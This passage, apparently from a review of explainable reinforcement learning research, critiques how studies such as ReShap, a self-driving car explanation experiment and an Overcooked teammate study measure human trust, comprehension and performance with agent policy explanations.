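Some recent work still measures trust only by asking for a rating. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) converts a neural-network policy into a simpler one that people can read, such as a decision tree. The paper's description of the method includes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch paired clips of the original and simplified policies and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. In the reported study, however, 50 people worked out a decision tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man situations and then gave the tree a single trust rating.

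Neither version can show whether trust is appropriate, because neither includes a clearly worse policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision tree scored almost exactly as well as the policy it copied, so people watching the paired clips should trust both about equally.

The researchers also made a simplified policy using linear regression, which kept only 64% of the same policy's score in Ms. Pac-Man. In LunarLander, a policy made this way crashed the lander. Asking people to rate the linear policy as well would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether they trusted it less than the decision tree.

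The study tested comprehension separately by checking whether people correctly worked out which action the tree led to. But the tree's conditions referred to numbered features with no obvious meaning in the game, so people could follow the branches correctly without understanding what the agent was doing.

*CausalXRL* (2026) also assessed trust by asking people how far they agreed with statements about the agents.

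### Computing experience and a crash

The best explanation may also depend on the reader. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with 231 people and a simulated self-driving car. The car's policy was a small decision tree, so it could be explained completely and accurately. Each person saw the policy in one of four formats: the tree itself, a text generated from the tree, a simplified text, or a short program.

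Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy drove the car in both. They then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, and answered the same questions again after receiving an explanation. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(c_i^{\text{after}}\delta_i^{\text{after}}-c_i^{\text{before}}\delta_i^{\text{before}}\right)$$

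Here δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is confidence, from 0.2 to 1. If someone gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6, then a correct one with a confidence of 0.8, that question adds 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Someone who is wrong both times but whose confidence falls from 1 to 0.2 still gains 0.8, because being less sure of a wrong answer is an improvement.

People who saw the tree answered more questions correctly than those who read either text, by an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 questions out of four. People who saw the tree or the program also had higher scores than those who read the simplified text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. The format had no significant effect on trust.

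The more computing experience people had, the better the tree and the program worked relative to the simplified text. Experience also reduced the texts' advantage over the program in ratings of usefulness. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. A developer who tests explanations only on colleagues could therefore choose a format that suits programmers but confuses passengers. The evidence for this is limited because only 46 people reported any computing experience, and they judged their own level.

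Seeing the crash made people's attitude towards the agent less favourable (p < 0.05), but it had no detectable effect on their prediction scores or their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use the agent. The researchers couldn't draw a conclusion about trust because the data didn't meet the assumptions of their test. An effect on one rating out of several is weak evidence. If it is real, a commuter who happens to see one of two services crash may like it less than the other, even if both run the same policy.

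A less favourable attitude isn't necessarily a bias, since a crash is evidence that the car can crash. The people who saw the car reach the finish line did not see that evidence.

### Explanations from a teammate

In the car study, people had time to read and think. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations during Overcooked, a fast cooking game in which a person and an agent share a kitchen (*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*). One part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The system turned these choices into short messages, which it sent at least six seconds apart and only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way.

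The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, played four 80-second sessions. Fourteen received no messages, fourteen read messages on screen and ten heard them.

| Group | Average score | Average improvement per session |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 125.00 | 5.39 |
| Text | 114.17 (both message groups combined) | 8.00 |
| Audio | 114.17 (both message groups combined) | 11.20 |

People scored lower with the messages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 points worse to 4 points better, so the study, though small, is good evidence against a large benefit for players like these. People who received messages seemed to improve faster, but this could also be chance (p = 0.236).

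Ratings of mental workload didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, which would have limited both how much the messages helped and how much effort they took.

People who heard the messages tended to rate the agent as less trustworthy (p = 0.10). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that this is because the messages exposed the agent's habit of announcing one subtask and then switching to another. If so, the lower ratings reflect a real flaw in the agent.
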